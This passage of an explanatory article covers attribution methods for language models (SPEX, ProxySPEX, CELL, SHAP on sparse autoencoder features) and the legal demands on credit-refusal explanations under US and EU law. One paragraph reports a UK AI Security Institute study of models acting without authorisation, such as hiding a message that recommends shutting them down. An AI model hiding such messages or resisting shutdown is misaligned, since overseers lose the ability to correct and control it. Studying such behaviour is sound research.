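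Checking every combination soon becomes impossible. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. SPEX, which Kang and colleagues introduced, relies on only a few combinations mattering and can fail if many do. It writes the model's score as a sum of terms, one for each set of words, where a term switches sign whenever one of its words is masked or restored. SPEX chooses its masks with an error-correcting code, which is normally used to recover a message from a noisy signal, and uses the resulting scores to find the large terms.

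SPEX can handle about 1,000 features. On long inputs, it predicted the model's output when parts of the input were randomly masked up to 20% better than methods that don't account for interactions between features. In one question with 128 sentences of background text, the most important three-way combination it found was the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to study a mistake by GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model. In their version of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading *away* from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model got this wrong 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle instead of the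 altered one. Describing the same situation without those words, to see whether the error disappears, would test this hypothesis.

The drawback is the number of queries, about 20,000 for 100 features according to Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a combination of words matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. Boosted decision trees learn this kind of pattern well, so ProxySPEX trains them to imitate the language model on masked prompts, then extracts the interactions from the trees. It matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the queries. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) made the extraction step from two to more than 10,000 times faster, but did not reduce the number of queries to the language model.

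Butler and colleagues also report that SHAP did worse in this kind of test than predicting the average output every time. However, random masks usually hide about half the words, while Kernel SHAP gives most weight to copies of the prompt with almost all or almost none of the words hidden. The result shows that SHAP values are a poor way to predict the effect of hiding half a prompt, but it doesn't show that they divide the credit incorrectly.

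### A small edit that changes the response

CEM looks for a small change that alters the predicted class, but a written response has no class. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, replace the class with a score that compares the old and new responses. Their method, CELL, looks for the smallest edit to the prompt that pushes this score past a threshold. They offer three scores:

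- *Preference* uses a model trained to predict which of two responses is more helpful. The score is the difference between the two responses' ratings.
- *Contradiction* uses a classifier that detects conflicting statements. The score is the probability that the new response contradicts the original, minus the probability that the original contradicts itself.
- The score for summaries rewards similar prompts with dissimilar responses. It equals 0.2a + 0.8(1 − b), where a is the word overlap between the prompts and b is the overlap between the responses. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.3, the score is 0.74.

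CELL splits the prompt into short pieces, masks some of them, and has another language model fill the gaps, so the edited prompt usually reads naturally. It then queries the model being explained, scores the responses, and continues from the most promising edits until it finds a contrast or runs out of queries. A simpler version tries editing each piece, keeps the best edit, and repeats. For a prompt of 100 words, this version could take 5,050 queries.

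In one example, the model responded to a question about right-wing conservatism by calling political trends complex. Without the words "right-wing" in the question, it gave a response that contradicted the first. The table shows how often CELL succeeded with Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on 500 prompts about moral questions. Edit size is the number of word changes as a share of the prompt's length.

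| Words per piece | Found a less helpful response | Edit size | Found a contradictory response | Edit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 16% | 58% | 19% |
| 2 | 95% | 21% | 71% | 26% |
| 3 | 95% | 29% | 68% | 32% |

Editing a fifth of the words in a question can change its meaning, and a different response is then reasonable. Luss and colleagues also compared CELL with asking a language model to write the edit. CELL's edits led to contradictions 75% to 85% of the time, compared with 12% to 15% for the language model's edits. But CELL tries many edits and keeps the one with the best contradiction score, so it has more chances to find a contradiction by chance. Its success rate was also higher when the model was set to respond more randomly. Users should rerun both the original and the edited prompt several times before they trust a contrast.

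The researchers relied on automatic judges. They didn't test whether the contrasts help people predict a model's responses, a task they consider impossible for people.

### SHAP on features inside the model

Researchers can also apply SHAP to a language model's internal features instead of the words in its prompt. The output of an internal layer is a long list of numbers that are hard to interpret one at a time. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network trained to rewrite this list as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as a topic or tone.

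Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested SHAP on such features in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They trained a linear probe to predict from 32,768 features whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and used SHAP to explain the probe. They then increased 116 features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much each increase shifted the model's next-word prediction toward "wonderful" rather than "awful". The table shows how well each set of scores correlated with these effects.

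| Score | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Probe weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |

SHAP gave some indication of which features mattered but none of whether they pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful". The probe's weights gave some indication of that direction but none of which features mattered. Only SHAP's correlation with the size of a feature's effect and the weights' correlation with its direction were statistically significant.

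Averaging helps explain SHAP's failure on direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's SHAP values over many sentences and took the baseline from the same collection, so the differences from the baseline nearly cancel, and the sign of the average depends on which sentences happened to be in each sample. If a feature has a weight of +2 and averages 0.30 in the baseline sentences and 0.28 in the test sentences, its average SHAP value is 2 × (0.28 − 0.30) = −0.04, although increasing the feature always raises the probe's score.

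SHAP values for single sentences did somewhat better than the averages. Among features active in the sentence, they still correlated only weakly (0.14) with whether removing a feature raised or lowered the output, compared with −0.31 for the averages. This may be partly because SHAP explained the probe while the intervention changed GPT-2, which need not use a feature in the same way as a probe trained on its output.

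In another test, the researchers added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, or deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, and checked whether SHAP could pick out the features that had changed. It scored 0.79 for additions and 0.52 for deletions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Several attribution methods also agreed with one another much better than with the interventions, so agreement between them was poor evidence that they were right. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) likewise warns that a feature's strong association with a behaviour need not mean that changing the feature has a large effect.

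### What the prompt reveals about the reasoning

Attribution to the prompt can show that a model's answer depends on a particular sentence, or on two sentences together, but not what the model does with them. Suppose one model has memorised the answer to every sum of two-digit numbers and another has learned to carry digits. If they give the same output for every altered prompt, LIME, SHAP and CELL will explain them identically. Butler and colleagues describe ProxySPEX as a way to find which combinations of inputs matter, before using other methods to investigate how the model computes with them.

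Many models now write out their reasoning, but that text can misrepresent the computation that produced the answer. *llmSHAP* suggests treating the written steps as features and measuring how much each contributes to the final answer. This could identify a step that makes no difference to the answer, but it wouldn't show how the model produced the steps.

### Evaluations of released models

In an independent audit from November 2026, Delaunay applied LIME and Kernel SHAP directly to seven publicly available "decision models" from companies including Cloudflare and Together AI. These are language models adapted to return probabilities for a fixed list of answers, which avoids the problem of scoring free text. A Kernel SHAP explanation took 13 to 54 seconds on the five fastest models.

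The explanations were practical to compute but often fitted the model badly. On one set of yes/no questions, the weighted sum typically captured only about 3% of the variation in the model's probabilities. One difficulty is that these models are often nearly certain. If two clues both support an answer, removing one might lower the probability only from 98.9% to 94.3%, which makes the clue look unimportant. Delaunay instead tried explaining the log-odds, a scale that spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1. This helped to detect rules where either of two words was enough, but did worse on rules that required both. It brought no consistent benefit on ordinary text.

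The audit also found that asking a second question in the same request changed 15.2% of one model's multiple-choice answers. A company that asks several questions in one request but explains each separately may therefore explain a different answer from the one its system acted on.

Developers can see inside their models, so they can also use methods that examine the internals instead of scoring the words in a prompt. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports experimenting with three such methods: sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs (which trace how internal features influence one another) and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's internal state).

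The UK AI Security Institute used a method closer to LIME's to study what makes models act without authorisation, for example by hiding a message that recommends shutting them down. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) randomly varied 12 features of 11 test scenarios, such as whether the model faced replacement, and fitted a regression to more than 600,000 responses from 23 language models. Giving the model a goal, or a conflict between its goal and people's wishes, had some of the largest effects. Because the researchers chose meaningful changes and varied them independently, the results are easier to interpret than scores for thousands of tokens. But these results are averages over many scenarios, so they can't explain why a model hid one particular message.

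## Can the methods supply the reasons that lenders must give?

A lender in the United States that refuses a loan must tell the applicant why. If a machine-learning model made the decision, the output of a method like SHAP may end up in a legal document called an adverse action notice. The law then sets the purpose of the explanation, which the methods don't specify.

### What US law requires

The duty dates from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and a federal rule called Regulation B sets out the details. The lender generally has 30 days to send the applicant either the specific reasons or a notice of the right to ask for them, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB, publishes an official interpretation of the rule, under which the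 lender must disclose the "principal reasons" for the refusal. The rule and its interpretation add several conditions:

- The reasons must be specific. It isn't enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's qualifying score.
- They must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, even if the applicant can't see what a factor has to do with creditworthiness.
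- The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but the interpretation considers more than four unlikely to help.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In an example that America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes, a lender can simply list "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short.

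Shanklin and colleagues describe two main purposes for the notices. Lenders who must state their reasons should be less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can correct errors in their records or improve their chances next time.

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. The first, in 2022, told lenders they must give specific reasons even if their algorithm makes the reasons hard to identify. The second, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), told them not to rely on the sample reasons in the official forms when those reasons don't fit the case. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, although the bureau said at the time that its withdrawals were "not necessarily final".

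The withdrawal had a limited effect because the circulars only interpreted existing law. Shanklin and colleagues note that the Act and the official interpretation of Regulation B still require accurate reasons. A 2026 change to Regulation B removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its results, but kept the notice requirement. A lender that uses a neural network therefore has the same duty to give accurate reasons as one that uses a simple points table.

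### How one bank would rank the reasons

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to produce these reasons from any model, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe the procedure, which works as follows:

1. Choose a reference profile that the bank would approve.
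2. Convert the predicted probabilities of default, p, into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and take the difference between the applicant and the reference.
3. Put closely related features into groups, such as several measures of missed payments.
4. Switch the groups from the reference's values to the applicant's, one at a time, and record how much each switch changes the log-odds. Average each group's effect over all possible orders.
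5. Give the groups with the largest averages as the reasons.

This method is Baseline Shapley (B-Shap), a version of SHAP that uses one approved profile as the baseline. Nair and colleagues consider exact calculation practical for up to about 20 groups. They reject LIME for this task because a linear approximation fitted near the applicant may describe the model badly at an approved profile far away.

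They illustrated the procedure on simulated data about 50,000 credit card customers. The bank refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 25%, and the reference profile's chance is 1.6%. The table shows how B-Shap divides the difference for two refused applicants.

| Group of features | Applicant with a 29.4% chance of default | Applicant with an 85.8% chance of default |
|---|---|---|
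| Length of credit history | 59.4% | 30.2% |
| Missed payments | 0% | 75.7% |
| Recent credit inquiries | 36.2% | 0% |
| Balances | 3.9% | −5.5% |
| Utilisation (use of available credit) | 0.5% | −0.3% |

The first applicant's notice would name her credit history and recent inquiries, and the second's would name missed payments and credit history. Both lists are short and easy to understand.

Nair and colleagues also want lenders to restrict the model itself. For instance, more missed payments should never lower the predicted risk, because a lender couldn't reasonably explain a decision that relied on such a relationship. They object to models whose output jumps, as a decision tree's does, because two almost identical applicants can get quite different predictions. They concede that the jumps may be small in a large ensemble of trees.

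### Which of the bank's choices the law supports

B-Shap's explanation depends heavily on the choice of reference profile. The first applicant's log-odds are 3.24 above the reference but only 0.22 above the cut-off for approval. About 93% of the difference that B-Shap divides is therefore between the reference and someone the bank would just approve. If most people who barely qualify also have short credit histories, her short history better explains why she isn't an excellent customer than why the bank refused her.

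Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the cut-off, because the notice must explain why the bank refused an application rather than approving it. The official interpretation gives two example methods and requires neither. One supports their argument, because it compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, while the other compares her with all applicants.

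Using the approved profile closest to the applicant's as the baseline would cause a different problem. If that profile differed from hers only in having lower utilisation, B-Shap would attribute the whole difference in scores to utilisation and none of it to missed payments, however much the missed payments had raised her score. Using an average of people just above the cut-off would avoid this.

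Grouping can change which reasons appear. Without grouping, the second applicant's two largest contributions come from the number of accounts recently past due and the total amount past due. A two-reason notice would mention missed payments twice and leave out credit history. But a group may be too vague for the notice. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a large contribution from a group about revolving credit doesn't show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low. The bank also can't always get a group's contribution by adding up its features' ordinary SHAP values. The second applicant's two balance features have separate contributions that add up to −0.17, but they contribute −0.33 as a group.

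Shanklin and colleagues take the grouping and the number of reasons as given, so their analysis doesn't settle how to choose either. The official interpretation discourages long lists but also forbids leaving out a principal reason. If five groups contribute about equally, a lender that always gives four reasons must justify leaving out the fifth.

They do examine how B-Shap handles features that act together, using the example of an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high utilisation raise her log-odds by 4, but only when she has both. Delinquency (missed payments) adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

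| Problem | B-Shap contribution | Fall in log-odds if only this problem is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. If the high utilisation were an error in her credit record, she would have no reason to check it, although correcting it would help her more than correcting either of the listed problems.

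Ranking by the last column can fail too. Suppose a penalty applies when *either* of two problems is present, and she has both. Correcting only one wouldn't remove the penalty, so neither would appear as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law's purposes count against B-Shap's ranking in some cases but don't supply a rule to replace it.

### A reason for refusal is not advice

Suppose the bank refuses anyone more than 6 above the reference in log-odds. The applicant with four problems is at 9.5. The four methods would give her different things:

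| Method | What she would receive |
|---|---|
| LIME (very narrow kernel, with problems replaced by the reference's values) | Scores of 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, with credit history and utilisation first |
| SHAP (with the approved reference as baseline) | Scores of 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, with delinquency and inquiries first |
| CEM (with good values counted as additions) | "Low utilisation would have got you the loan", or the same for a longer credit history |
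| ProfWeight | A rule from a different model, such as "refused because of delinquency" |

CEM's answer is the most useful if she wants to reapply. Lower utilisation would take her to 5.5 and get her approved, whereas clearing up the delinquency would leave her at 6.5. But CEM's answer would make a poor notice by itself, because it omits the delinquency, which contributed heavily to the refusal.

The length of someone's credit history can be a principal reason for refusing her, even though she can only wait for it to grow. Adding a co-applicant might get her approved, but if most approved customers have none, the lack of one is hardly why the bank refused her. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes *recourse*, which means getting a better result in future, from *contestability*, which concerns whether the original decision was right. A US notice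 is meant to help with both, but Regulation B doesn't require the lender to say what change would be enough for approval.

ProfWeight's rule could supply the reasons for a notice only if the bank used the simple model itself to make its decisions.

### What European law adds

In the leading European case, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court asked the EU's highest court what that means in practice.

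According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment in case C-203/22, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because that would be neither a concise nor an intelligible explanation. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

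The Court suggests that a company could tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation resembles CEM's more than SHAP's scores. But one such change doesn't describe the procedure, so a company using CEM would probably also need to explain how it uses the data in general.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when someone uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision about a person. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that high-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, because it is not among the exceptions in the amended text reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*.

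But the EU postponed the main rules on high-risk systems in 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the group of systems that includes credit scoring. The postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so it is unclear whether a refused applicant can already rely on Article 86.

### When the lender chooses the explanation

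These laws assume that an explanation can help someone challenge the company that provides it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that post-hoc methods can't be relied on to do this. A developer who is debugging a model wants the most informative explanation. A bank that expects a complaint has an incentive to choose the one that is hardest to contest, and it has four ways to influence the result without breaking any rule of the method:

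- *The method.* LIME and SHAP can give different reasons for the same decision.
- *Its settings*, such as LIME's kernel width.
- *The model.* In one of their tests, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP values could differ considerably even for someone who got the same prediction from both.
- *The reference data.* In a simple example with two groups of people, changing the baseline from one group to everybody moved almost all the credit from one feature to another.

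The last option could defeat the anti-discrimination purpose of a notice. If a bank compares a refused woman only with other women, interventional SHAP gives her sex a score of zero, however heavily the model penalises women.

Counterfactual explanations leave the bank just as much choice. On the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each person. A bank could pick one that an applicant can't act on, or one that avoids a sensitive feature. In one example, a boosted-tree model and a logistic regression made the same decision, but fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the boosted trees also worked for the logistic regression.

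An outside examiner could check whether an explanation fits the model only by querying the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with that access should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing how the model treats men and women. This argument is convincing for a regulator but less so for an applicant, who can't query the model and knows her own history. If a notice lists a missed payment that never happened, she can dispute it, while an examiner who studies overall patterns might never notice the error.

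They also claim that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its decision. That is right if nobody has defined "reason", but a regulator could specify the baseline, the grouping and the way to rank factors. The bank would then have much less freedom, and everyone could check the same calculation. Shanklin and colleagues' work on notices moves in this direction, although it also shows how much US law leaves unspecified.

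*ExpProof* (2025) proposes that a bank make a cryptographic commitment to its model, which keeps the model secret but prevents the bank from using a different one for different people. The bank then supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that it followed a fixed explanation procedure without revealing the model. This would stop it from switching methods after seeing the result, but the bank could still commit to a convenient model or baseline, so someone else would have to approve those choices.

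Other replies accept part of the criticism. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) argues that in some settings people need an explanation to contest a decision, but that feature scores and counterfactuals don't always give them grounds to do so. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that common explanations give the recipient little information if she knows almost nothing about the type of model, but become informative if she knows that the model is simple enough, such as a shallow decision tree for SHAP. A bank that wants its reasons to count as evidence may therefore have to restrict its model and prove to outsiders that it has done so.
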